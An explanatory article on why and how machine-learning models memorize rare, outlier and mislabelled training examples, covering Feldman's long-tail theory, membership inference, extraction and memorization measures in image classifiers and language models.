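# Memorization of rare and outlier training examples

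## What does it mean for a model to memorize a training example?

A model memorizes a training example when it retains something specific to that example, as opposed to a pattern that many examples share. Memorization matters for accuracy because some examples carry information that a model can get nowhere else, and for privacy because outsiders may be able to recover what a model has retained about a single record. The term has no settled definition. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten definitions for language models alone. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, doubt that anyone can clearly separate learning a general pattern from storing a sample.

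A *training set* is the collection of examples from which a model learns. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with a correct answer, its *label*. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and a *loss* function penalizes wrong or unconfident answers. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss over the training set. Language models are trained the same way, except that they predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) instead of a label, so the loss on a text is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. Developers usually train such a model on a huge general collection and then *fine-tune* it, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as adapting it to a particular task or domain. The fine-tuning data is often the sensitive part, and *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues,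 2026) gives patient records, hiring files and support tickets as examples.

In a hypothetical example, twenty operators of the same kind of plant pool 50,000 records of past incidents to train a model to handle the next one. Each record contains a short written account and a label giving the correct response, which is one of ten (shut down, switch to the backup supply, call the fire service and so on). Most of the records describe a few familiar failures, but some kinds of incident appear only once. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) considered 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. Real incident data may or may not follow that pattern, but if the pool did, about 8,500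 of its records would be the only ones of their kind.

### Four kinds of "rare"

Feldman divides data into *subpopulations*, which are groups of similar examples. Close-up photographs of one bird species might form a subpopulation, and incidents of one kind form a subpopulation in the pool. The groups need not match any category that a person would name. Data has a *long tail* when many subpopulations are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. A *singleton* is the only training example from its subpopulation.

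One singleton in the pool describes a cooling pump that stalled because a loose plastic sheet blocked its intake. If blocked intakes account for about one incident in 50,000, another will probably turn up once the model is in use, and what the model learned from this record will help. Feldman calls such a record an *atypical example*. Its subpopulation has a frequency on the order of 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

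Now suppose the pump stalled because a light aircraft had hit the building. That record is an *outlier*. Its kind may never recur, so a model gains almost nothing by learning it. This record and the earlier one look alike in the training data because each kind has only one record, and Feldman's argument that accurate models have to memorize starts from this similarity.

Other papers use "outlier" more loosely. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) deliberately left the term undefined and ranked images by five scores of how well the rest of the data represents them. The scores mostly agreed. Among the clothing photographs on which they disagreed, the researchers found "shirts" that look like dresses or shorts, along with ambiguous items and labelling errors.

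A *mislabelled example* differs from the other kinds because its content may be ordinary. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) found such examples among the film-review sentences in a standard dataset, including "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", which is labelled "negative". The pool's equivalent is a routine valve leak that someone filed under "call the fire service". Thousands of correctly labelled leaks contradict that label, and a model that memorizes the error may do worse on the next leak.

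Common scores of how hard an example is to learn tend not to distinguish mislabelled examples from rare but correct ones. Maini and colleagues separated them by training a network on half of the data, continuing on the other half, and noting when the network began to get each first-half example wrong. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. On a set of small photographs with 10% of the labels deliberately corrupted, this forgetting time ranked a corrupted example ahead of a clean one 94% of the time, compared with 58% to 90% for scores from the first round of training.

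The fourth sense is a *unique detail in a common kind of record*. A routine pump failure belongs to one of the pool's largest subpopulations, but its report may name a technician who is mentioned nowhere else. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this kind of rarity by adding an invented patient identifier, such as ZYRA-4927, to each of a set of real diagnostic case reports. The medical content of each report overlaps with that of others, but the link between identifier and diagnosis appears in only one training example. When they gave a fine-tuned model the identifier without the case, it could reliably produce the right diagnosis only if it had memorized that link. Counting similar records would not detect this kind of rarity, which may be the most important kind for privacy.

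### Label memorization

Feldman's definition compares models trained with an example to models trained without it:

mem = Pr[correct when trained with the example] − Pr[correct when trained without it]

The model is "correct" on an example when it predicts the label the example has in the training set, even if that label is wrong. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the parameters' starting values.

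*Example: of 100 models trained on the whole pool, 95 give the right response to the plastic-sheet record. Of 100 trained on the pool minus that record, 15 do, so mem = 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80.*

Feldman counts a label as memorized when the value passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. A routine pump failure would have a value near zero, because the model can learn the same response from the other pump failures. High accuracy on a training example alone is therefore not evidence of memorization.

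Memorization is also different from overfitting, the point in training after which a model gets worse on new data. The two are connected because the average of mem over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. But this average doesn't identify which records are memorized, and Usynin and colleagues point to evidence that memorization usually comes before overfitting and that memorizing particular examples can improve accuracy on new ones. How strange an example is to the model is also a poor guide to whether it has been memorized. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models (2021)* reports that an image generator trained on handwritten digits gave quite ordinary probability to some of the images it had highly memorized.

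Measuring mem directly is impractical for large datasets. Estimating it for 50,000 examples with a standard deviation of 0.1 would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) avoided this by training a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. Each model counts as "with" for the examples it was trained on and "without" for the rest.

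For text, researchers use the probability that the model assigns to the passage instead of whether the model's answer is correct, and call the resulting measure counterfactual memorization. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues estimate it with only two models, each trained on one half of the data, which makes the estimate noisier.

Only someone who has the training data and can retrain the model can make this measurement. From a mem of 0.80, the pool's managers would learn that the model's competence on blocked intakes depends on a single record, but the score by itself would be of no use to an outsider.

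### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to determine, from a model's behaviour, whether a record was in its training set. The simplest attack measures the model's loss on the record and classifies it as a member if the loss is below a threshold. This produces false positives on easy records, which have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on them. Stronger attacks train *reference models*, some with the record and some without, and test which group the target model resembles.

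*Example: on the plastic-sheet record, reference models trained with it have a loss of about 0.4, and those trained without it about 2.5. The pool's model has a loss of 0.5, so the attacker concludes that the record was in the pool.*

Two common measures of an attack's success can give opposite impressions. The *AUC* is the chance that the attack scores a random training record above a random unused one, with 0.5 for guessing. The *true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate* is the share of training records it identifies while wrongly flagging almost no unused ones. An attack that identifies 1% of the training records with certainty and guesses at the rest has an AUC of about 0.505, which looks harmless, but it would expose 500 records in the pool. *Leak It (2026)* likewise argues that average scores in language models can hide a small set of highly exposed documents, some of which the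 model will reproduce word for word.

The attacker must already have the record, or a good guess at it, and can learn only whether it was in the training set. How much that reveals depends on the set. NIST's example of a sensitive case is a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data discloses the diagnosis. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference (2026)* adds the opposite case, a national census, where everyone is a member and confirming it reveals nothing. The pool of incident reports could resemble either case. If an operator has publicly denied that a pump ever stalled, and a journalist has a leaked draft of the report, a successful attack is strong evidence that the operator filed it. The same attack adds little if the rules require every operator to file every incident. Differential privacy limits these attacks by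 definition, because it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome only by a bounded amount. It usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### Extraction

Extraction means getting a model to output training text word for word or nearly so. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) define it more strictly. They call a string extractable if the model produces it exactly when given the text that preceded it in the training data and made to choose the most probable token at each step. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes "My phone number is" with the number.

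*Example: someone types the opening of the plastic-sheet account, "At 02:14 the intake pump at", and the model continues with the site, the sheet and the technician's name, all as in the record.*

A looser definition of memorization allows the model to choose its tokens partly at random. It measures how many tries an attacker needs for a given chance of getting at least one exact copy of the training example.

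Of the three measures, only extraction reveals content that the attacker did not already have, and it depends heavily on how developers built the model. A classifier that returns one of ten responses cannot output an account. A language model can, but if its fine-tuning loss covered only the response, it was not directly trained to reproduce the account.

### Why the measures disagree about the same record

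Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that all these measures belong to one family. Each tests whether the model gives something more probability than some reference would. But they use different references and different criteria for a positive result, which is enough to make their results differ widely.

Suppose the technician's eight-digit badge number appears in one account. A model trained without that account gives the right number a probability of one in 100 million. Training on the account raises the probability to one in 100,000. This thousandfold rise is a strong sign of membership and a large counterfactual effect. But an attacker who wanted the model to print the number would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, and would then have to pick it out from all the wrong ones.

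Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found training examples that they could detect but not practically extract. They trained a small language model once through about seven million texts and took the 1,000 candidates that their attack rated most likely to be in the training data. The attack was right about 713 of them, but the researchers could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability, and the easiest would have needed 230,000 attempts. A small model that saw each text once is a mild test of extraction, so the result does not mean that detectable examples are safe from extraction in general, but it does show that the risk of detection and the risk of extraction have to be measured separately.

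A model can also complete text that it hasn't memorized. Carlini and colleagues gave passages from one model's training data to GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them exactly, compared with 40% for the model trained on them. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models (2025)* treats extraction as proof that a passage was in the training data. That inference is reasonable for a long passage that nobody could guess, but much weaker for boilerplate.

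Label memorization is also close to zero for each copy when two operators file the same account of an incident, because if one copy is removed, the model can still learn the response from the other. Yet the repetition makes the wording easier to extract. A model can also memorize a record's text without memorizing its label. Thousands of other records support the label of the routine pump failure, so its mem is negligible, but they don't support the technician's name, and a language model trained on the full account could still recite it.

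*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that no general rule allows one measure to be inferred from the other. The paper constructs one model that memorizes a record in the counterfactual sense, although the record can never be extracted, and another from which a secret can be extracted in full, although every loss-based score shows no sign of memorization. Because both models were purpose-built, they show that such cases are possible but not how often ordinary training produces them.

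## Why would a model need to memorize rare examples?

Feldman points out that the most accurate image and text classifiers typically get 95% to 100% of their training examples right, even on tasks where they get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. The same training methods also reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when its labels are completely random. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so those models must have memorized them. This conflicts with the textbook view that a model shouldn't memorize anything. On that view, fitting an odd example takes extra complexity, which usually makes a model worse on new data. Developers therefore add *regularization*, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting oddities.

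Feldman's explanation, known as the long-tail theory, is that the main obstacle to accuracy is a shortage of data on rare cases, more than errors in the labels. Some rare cases will come up again and some won't, and a training algorithm can reliably learn the ones that will only if it fits both.

### One record cannot show how common its kind is

The theory treats data as a mixture of subpopulations whose frequencies are unknown in advance. In the pool, a kind of incident with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the next 50,000 incidents, so the response to it is worth learning. The response to a kind that accounts for one incident in a billion is not. But if each kind has only one record, the two look equally rare, as the plastic-sheet and aircraft records do.

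In one of Feldman's examples, half of all the data comes from n/2 kinds with a frequency of 1/n each, and the other half from n²/2 kinds with a frequency of 1/n² each. For n = 50,000, that is 25,000 kinds that each account for one example in 50,000, and 1.25 billion kinds that each account for one in 2.5 billion. A training set of 50,000 examples would then hold about 34,000 singletons (examples that are the only one of their kind in the set), and only about 9,000 of them would belong to the more frequent kinds. If an algorithm could identify those 9,000, it could ignore the other 25,000 and lose almost no accuracy. Without that information, every singleton has the same 27% chance of being worth learning. An algorithm that gets half of its training set wrong is more than 13 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one.

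If a model doesn't fit a record whose kind recurs, it will get that kind wrong repeatedly. Fitting a record whose kind never recurs doesn't help, but in the basic version of the theory it does no harm either. The best policy is therefore to fit every singleton.

Standard guarantees about accuracy on new data don't account for this effect because they have to hold for any set of frequencies, including those where every singleton is an outlier. Anyone who used them to decide how many labels a model should memorize would conclude that it should memorize none of the singletons' labels.

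### The cost of each unfitted singleton

In the basic model, each subpopulation is a single point, so all incidents of one kind look the same. The frequency of each kind comes at random from a list of possible frequencies (the total is then rescaled to 1), and the correct labels come separately from a distribution over labelling rules. Feldman's main inequality says how much an algorithm A loses by not fitting singletons:

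err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[number of singletons that A gets wrong]

Here err(A) is A's expected error on new examples. The term opt is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could reach with the same amount of data. It isn't zero, because even the best algorithm has to guess on kinds that never appeared in training. The last factor is the expected number of singletons that the model labels wrongly after training on them. That leaves τ₁ (tau-one), the cost per singleton:

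τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is a possible frequency of a kind, and E averages over the possible frequencies. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once among n records with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, since one record must be of that kind and the other n − 1 must not. The factor n cancels. In the denominator, the remaining α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ weights each possible frequency by how likely it is to make a kind appear exactly once. The numerator has an extra factor of α, the probability that the next incident is of the same kind. So τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has been seen exactly once.

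The proof relies on frequencies and labels being independent in this model. Whether the algorithm gets a singleton wrong is therefore unrelated to how common its kind is, so each wrong singleton adds τ₁ to the expected error. The best algorithm avoids all of this added error by repeating the observed label for every kind in the training set and making its best guess for the rest. It can do this without knowing the list of frequencies. The full theorem has a similar term for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on, and it holds for every individual training set as well as on average.

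### The Zipf example

The earlier estimate of 8,500 singletons in the pool, or 17% of its records, assumed a *Zipf distribution* (the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on). For 50,000 kinds and 50,000 records, Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Each unfitted singleton therefore adds about one mistake per 106,000 new incidents. The rarest kind has a frequency of only 0.09/n, so leaving a typical singleton unfitted causes about five times as many mistakes as this worst case would suggest.

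One mistake in 106,000 is negligible, but the losses add up over 8,500 singletons. If a model got all of them wrong, the loss would be 0.47 × 17%, or about 8%. A model that guesses among ten equally common responses will be right one time in ten, which reduces the loss to about 7%.

The best possible error in this setting is about 15%, all of it from kinds of incident that are missing from the training set. A model that learned everything except the singletons would get about 22% of new incidents wrong. With only two possible responses, guessing works better, so the best algorithm has an error of 8.5%, and one that guesses on singletons has an error 4 percentage points higher. Any training method that prevents memorization, such as differentially private training, loses accuracy in this way.

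### When the argument fails

A pool can contain many singletons and still give little reason to fit them. Feldman proves that τ₁ is negligible if every kind of incident is either fairly common or so rare that it will never recur. For 50,000 records, with half of all incidents belonging to the very rare kinds, this holds if no kind has a frequency between one in five billion and about 25 in 50,000. A kind that should have 25 records almost never has just one, so a singleton is nearly certain to be an outlier. Fitting no singletons then adds at most 1/n to an algorithm's error, or one extra mistake in 50,000 incidents. The theory applies only if a substantial share of the data belongs to kinds with frequencies near 1/n, and whether real incident records look like that is an empirical question.

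It also assumes that nothing in a record indicates how common its kind is. An engineer might dispute that, since anyone who read the two reports about stalled pumps would guess that loose plastic sheets are more common than aircraft strikes. A training method that could use such knowledge might leave the aircraft record unfitted with little loss of accuracy.

The inequality is also only about fitting a record, which doesn't always require memorizing it. If the other pump failures had already implied the right response to the plastic-sheet incident, the model would have fitted that record with hardly any memorization. A large language model fine-tuned on the pool might likewise pick the right response to a blocked intake from its general training. Sometimes, though, the other records determine the label only through a rule that the training algorithm can't find in a reasonable time, so the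 algorithm still has to memorize the label.

Finally, because no two real incident reports are identical, fitting one report is useful only if it improves predictions on similar ones. Feldman notes that changing a model's answers on its exact training examples from right to wrong can leave its accuracy on new data almost unchanged. The extended version of the theory therefore assumes *coupling*, which means that the model's predictions on a training example resemble its predictions on the rest of that example's subpopulation. A number λ₁ between 0 and 1 measures the strength of this link for singletons, and each unfitted singleton now adds λ₁ × τ₁ to the expected error.

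Coupling is easy to show for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. If the members of each subpopulation are closer to one another than to anything else, λ₁ is 1. Feldman also proves strong coupling for a class of linear classifiers if the data has very many dimensions and the subpopulations are nearly unrelated. No such proof exists for deep neural networks. The argument that coupling also occurs in them relies on their resemblance to these simpler methods and on later experiments by Feldman and Zhang.

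### Wrong labels

The basic model has no labelling errors. If labels can be wrong, fitting a singleton is still the best policy as long as its observed label is more likely to be correct than any other label. If it is more likely by a margin of κ (kappa), each unfitted singleton adds at least κ × τ₁ to the expected error.

*Example: in 20% of the pool's records, a faulty form replaces the correct response with one of the ten picked at random. A singleton's label is then right with probability 0.82, and each of the other nine responses with probability 0.02, so κ = 0.80. Leaving the record unfitted still costs 80% of what it would cost with perfect labels.*

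About 18% of the singletons in this pool have the wrong label, and the best algorithm memorizes those errors too, because no other record contradicts them. The misfiled valve leak is different because the other leaks contradict its label. Feldman argues that errors in most standard datasets are few and fall mainly on unusual examples. Developers who tune for accuracy on such data will end up with methods that memorize labels aggressively.

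### A case where fitting the rare group pays off

Feldman's inequality shows how much error a model adds by not fitting training examples, but it doesn't guarantee that a model that fits all of them will do well. In *Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues built a simple case in which they could prove both that not fitting adds error and that a model that fits everything does well.

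The motivating example is film reviews. Each review's score is its number of positive phrases minus its number of negative ones. Positive reviews cluster around some score μ, and most negative reviews cluster around −μ. But a few negative reviews contain a lot of praise before they criticize the film, and these cluster around 3μ. Each cluster is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with the same spread.

A linear classifier has only one cut-off, somewhere between −μ and μ, so it labels the rare negative reviews as positive. If half of all reviews are negative and a tenth of those are rare, its error can't fall below about 5%, however far apart the clusters are. In general, this minimum is about (1 − p)/2, where p is the share of negative reviews that are typical. A classifier that fits a separate Gaussian to the rare cluster can bring its error close to zero if the clusters are far enough apart and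 there is enough data. The difference in error between the two classifiers shrinks as the rare cluster gets smaller.

In most of their simulations, Bolatov and colleagues used 7,000 training examples, about 350 of them in the rare cluster, so the rare examples were far from being singletons. Their better classifier also had the right number of clusters built in. They prove that a model needs spare capacity for rare groups, which is a weaker claim than that it needs to memorize individual records.

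### Why a model might keep irrelevant details too

The argument so far concerns labels. A label that picks one of ten responses carries just over three bits of information, and a model could in principle store those bits without storing the technician's name or the time of the incident. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which a model cannot store the label without also storing such details.

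In one task, each example is a row of yes-or-no features, and the model has to identify the subpopulation it came from. Each subpopulation has fixed values for a small random subset of the features, and the rest are random in each example. Experiments with this task used 1,000 features, of which a typical subpopulation fixed about 170. Given many examples from the same subpopulation, a model could identify the fixed features because they never vary. With only one example, it can't tell which features are fixed, so it can't discard the roughly 830 irrelevant ones without also discarding useful ones.

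The other task is a simplified version of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden string of d random bits. Each example shows the string up to a random point, with some bits changed, and the label is the next bit. The model may later be asked about any position, so it needs to remember all the bits it saw.

Brown and colleagues measure retention by *mutual information*, which here means how much someone who already knows everything about the subpopulations, but has not seen the training set, could learn about that set from the model. The measure therefore excludes general knowledge and counts only information specific to the sample. They prove that every algorithm with near-optimal accuracy must retain on the order of n × d bits, a constant fraction of all the information in the training set. The result is stronger for the string task, where the model must retain nearly everything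 about its singletons as its error approaches the optimum. Both results hold for any type of model and any training method.

The proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent of one another and that their number is matched to the size of the training set, so that many singletons occur. With as many equally common subpopulations as examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons. With many more examples than subpopulations, there would be no singletons and the guarantee would weaken. The proofs also assume that the algorithm can't distinguish useful details from useless ones. This partly fits the plastic-sheet record, since a model trained from scratch has no basis for identifying whether the sheet, the site or the hour determined the right response. But a language model with broad general training may have learned enough to treat the technician's name as probably irrelevant.

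The theorems cover only whether a model retains information, not how easily someone can recover it. To test recovery, Brown and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on 500 examples from 500 subpopulations and then tried to reconstruct singletons. The attacker knew a singleton's label and could query the model for probabilities. One attack started with random features, went through them one at a time, and kept whichever value made the label more probable. It reconstructed the singletons from a logistic regression, a simple linear model, without error. On a small neural network, the better of two attacks got about 98% of the features right.

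The network also stored details before it could use them to classify new examples. About 750 steps into one training run, the attack recovered almost 90% of the features, while the network still misclassified nearly every new example from the same subpopulations. But each subpopulation in this task has its own label, so the probability of that label depends heavily on one record. In the pool, thousands of kinds share ten responses, so the same attack would have much less information to use.

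A model needs to retain less irrelevant detail as it sees more examples of the same kind. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated how fast this requirement shrinks for Gaussian clusters of points with d numerical coordinates. Such points are closer to the internal representations of neural networks than rows of yes-or-no features. The clusters were set up so that one example is enough to learn each one. With k examples of a cluster, any reasonably accurate algorithm has to retain on the order of d/k bits of irrelevant information in total. Simple algorithms come close to this minimum as long as k is no more than about √d.

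Ten examples of a kind therefore reduce what the model must retain to roughly a tenth. In the yes-or-no feature task, this amount falls much faster, by a factor of about four with each added example. When the data is a mixture of many clusters, those with the fewest examples contribute most to what the model must retain. Feldman and colleagues conclude that, in the Gaussian case, more data is the only way to reduce memorization without losing accuracy.

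### Rare features in new combinations

In the long-tail theory, a memorized record is useful only if a similar case comes up again. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) describes how a model may also combine what it memorized from several rare records to handle a case that resembles none of them.

*Example: the pool's model now predicts how many hours a plant will be offline. Many records show that restarting a pump takes 3 hours. One record combines a pump restart with a flooded cable duct and took 10 hours, so the duct added 7. Another combines a restart with a jammed gate and took 5 hours, so the gate added 2. For a new incident with all three problems, the model predicts 12 hours, although no record contains both the duct and the gate.*

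The paper's theory covers this additive case. Each input contains a few features, which occur independently, and their frequencies fall off according to a power law, of which the Zipf pattern is a borderline case. There are many more possible features than training examples, and training selects the smallest set of weights that fits the data as well as possible. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if the outputs contain no noise, the model recovers the common features exactly, along with nearly all of the rare features that appear in training, including ones that appear only once. This works by subtraction, as in the example. Few records contain two rare features, so once the model has the common features' contributions right, subtracting them usually leaves the contribution of a single rare feature. With noise, each feature seen only once adds an error of roughly the size of the noise, and the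 proof holds only if the frequencies fall off faster.

An additive model combines what it has memorized by design, so Zhou and colleagues also tested neural networks. The task was to add up the values of three images, most of which were handwritten digits. They gave each of ten unfamiliar written characters a value from 0 to 9 and put each into the training data once. The test cases contained two of these characters together, which never happened in training. Networks that processed each image separately before adding had a test loss of 0.14 to 0.18. With strong weight decay, a form of regularization that stopped them from fully fitting the training data, their loss rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A network that processed the three images as one stacked picture had a loss of about 23 with or without strong weight decay, so memorizing the rare characters did not help without a suitable architecture.

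The test reused the character images from training, so the networks had to recombine memorized images but not recognize new drawings of the same characters. Strong weight decay can also harm a network in ways unrelated to memorization. Even so, the result weakens the distinction between atypical examples and outliers. For example, if the report of an aircraft hitting the plant is also the only one to describe a pump buried in rubble, it could be useful after an earthquake, even though an aircraft may never hit the plant again.

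Combination can also spread mistakes. Zhou and colleagues note that memorization can do harm when a rare feature is mislabelled or coincides by chance with something irrelevant. If the flooded duct's record lists 10 hours when the correct figure is 6, every later prediction that involves a flooded duct will be 4 hours too long.

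## Which examples do trained models memorize?

Feldman's theory describes an idealized dataset that divides cleanly into subpopulations. Nobody can count the subpopulations in a real dataset, so Feldman and Zhang tested the theory indirectly. They estimated how strongly image classifiers memorize each training image, then checked whether the memorized images make the classifiers more accurate on new images. They used MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (50,000 small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes).

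### Scoring every training image at once

Measuring mem directly for n images with an error of σ takes about n/σ² training runs, because each image needs its own set of about 1/σ² models trained without it. Feldman and Zhang removed the factor of n by training each model on a random 70% of the data, which let them use the same models for every image. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of the smaller datasets. Each ImageNet photograph was in the training data for about 1,400 models and left out for about 600, which keeps the sampling error below about 0.025.

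The choice of 70% is a compromise, since a larger share would leave fewer models without each image. It also slightly changes what the score means. An image with one close twin in the training set scores near zero under the exact definition. In this experiment, the twin is also missing from 30% of the models trained without the image, so the image could score about 0.3. Some of the moderately memorized images may therefore have a close twin in the training set.

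About 32% of the ImageNet photographs scored 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images (36%) scored above 0.25. Images with scores near zero looked typical of their class, while those with scores near one were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Feldman's theory predicts this mixture, but it means that a high score doesn't show that an example is useful. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that research on memorization often lumps valid but unusual examples together with errors, although a developer would want a model to keep the unusual examples and ignore the errors.

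The scores were similar across several network designs of about equal accuracy. The researchers also tried retraining only the last layer of a network on each random subset, after the whole network had trained on all of CIFAR-100. This shortcut was 720 times faster but failed, finding only 38 images with scores above 0.25. The earlier layers had already learned to place the odd images close to others of their class, so the new last layer had little left to memorize. For the same reason, if the pool's managers deleted a record and retrained only the last layer, the network would probably keep most of what it had memorized about that record.

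### Do the memorized images help?

Removing the 32% of ImageNet photographs with memorization scores of 0.3 or more lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6 points. The gap is modest, but the memorized set includes mislabelled images, and removing those should help a model. Most of the random set consists of easy images that provide the same information as others.

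More specifically, the theory predicts that memorizing an image should help a model with new images of the same rare kind. Feldman and Zhang tested this with the same trained models. The *influence* of a training image on a test image is the increase in the chance that a model classifies the test image correctly when the training image is in its training set. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a mem score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

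| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on a single training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The two images in a pair usually look alike. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, an accident of how people collected the data. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those were similar images from different sources.

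The researchers then removed every CIFAR-100 training image that appeared in a pair, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, and trained 100 new networks. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The removed images had therefore helped the networks classify the few test images that resembled them, and nearly all of their benefit came from this.

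Models memorized little of MNIST because handwritten digits vary so little that the dataset contains few subpopulations. Each class also has about 6,000 examples, compared with 500 in CIFAR-100, so even an oddly drawn 7 usually has others like it. If all the incidents in the pool belonged to a few kinds with many examples each, memorizing them would help a model just as little.

The pairs cover only a small part of what the networks memorized. On CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 of the 18,099 images with scores above 0.25 had a detectable effect on any test image. But the test set has only 10,000 images, so it would contain no match for most rare kinds of image even if all of them recur. The experiment shows that some memorized images are useful, but not how many of the others are outliers.

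### Unusual documents in language models

For text, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) measured counterfactual memorization as how much training on a document changes the share of its tokens that a model predicts correctly. The researchers took about two million documents from each of three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia) and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. The models had 112 million parameters and were trained for 60 passes over their data.

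Text in an unusual form, such as passages in capital letters, tables, lists and documents that mix languages, had the highest memorization scores. One press announcement entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Reports of particular news events tended to come next. Template text had low scores. An options-trading notice that exists in many versions, with only the company and prices changed, scored 0.04. Even after 60 passes, 85% of the news documents had never scored above 0.2.

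Memorization scores peaked at intermediate difficulty. The documents that were hardest to predict, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, had low scores because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly. A strange document can therefore have a very high or very low score, depending on whether the model has learned it.

As with images, the documents that most affected a model's predictions on unseen text were ones it had memorized, but this influence dropped sharply for documents with memorization scores above 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of this highly memorized text is of low quality. Some of it may also have been useful for predicting documents that their small test sets didn't contain.

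### Memorization in bits

Training hundreds of models to score one dataset is expensive, and the result describes a training method more than any particular model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, developed a measure that applies to a single trained model. It relies on the link between prediction and compression: a text to which a model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits with that model's help. They compare the trained model with a *reference model*, which is usually larger and has learned from much more data, and which represents general knowledge of language. The *unintended memorization* of a text is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference:

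unintended memorization = log₂ [max(p_trained, p_reference) / p_reference]

*Example: the reference model gives one of the pool's accounts a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, so storing it takes 200 bits. The pool's model gives it 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The pool's model has memorized 50 bits of that account.*

The memorization score is zero if the trained model predicts the text no better than the reference model does, so general ability isn't counted as memorization. For example, a model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have memorized the answer or calculated it. If the reference model can do the arithmetic, the ability to calculate the answer doesn't raise the trained model's score.

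Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorize by training small models on random sequences of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another, so everything a model learns about them is memorization. As the researchers added sequences, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at an amount proportional to the model's size, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits. These figures are lower bounds, since a model might memorize more with a better training procedure.

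At that rate, a model with 20 million parameters can hold about 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes, which is roughly 100,000 of the random sequences. A dataset of real text can easily exceed this. When one did, the models memorized less about each text and learned more of the patterns that texts share. Their predictions on new text got worse as the dataset's size approached their capacity, and improved once it was well past it.

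A full model doesn't memorize all texts equally, however. Morris and colleagues examined a 20-million-parameter model that they had trained past its capacity on English web text with all duplicates removed. They scored the rarity of each text's words with a version of TF-IDF, a standard measure from text search, which here averages the following quantity over the words in the text:

log (number of texts in the dataset / number of times the word occurs in the dataset)

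Among texts with any unintended memorization, those with rarer words were memorized more. The text with the rarest words, a line of Japanese, was the third most memorized, and the model could reproduce it from a single token. Of the 20 most memorized texts, 17 contained passages in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew script.

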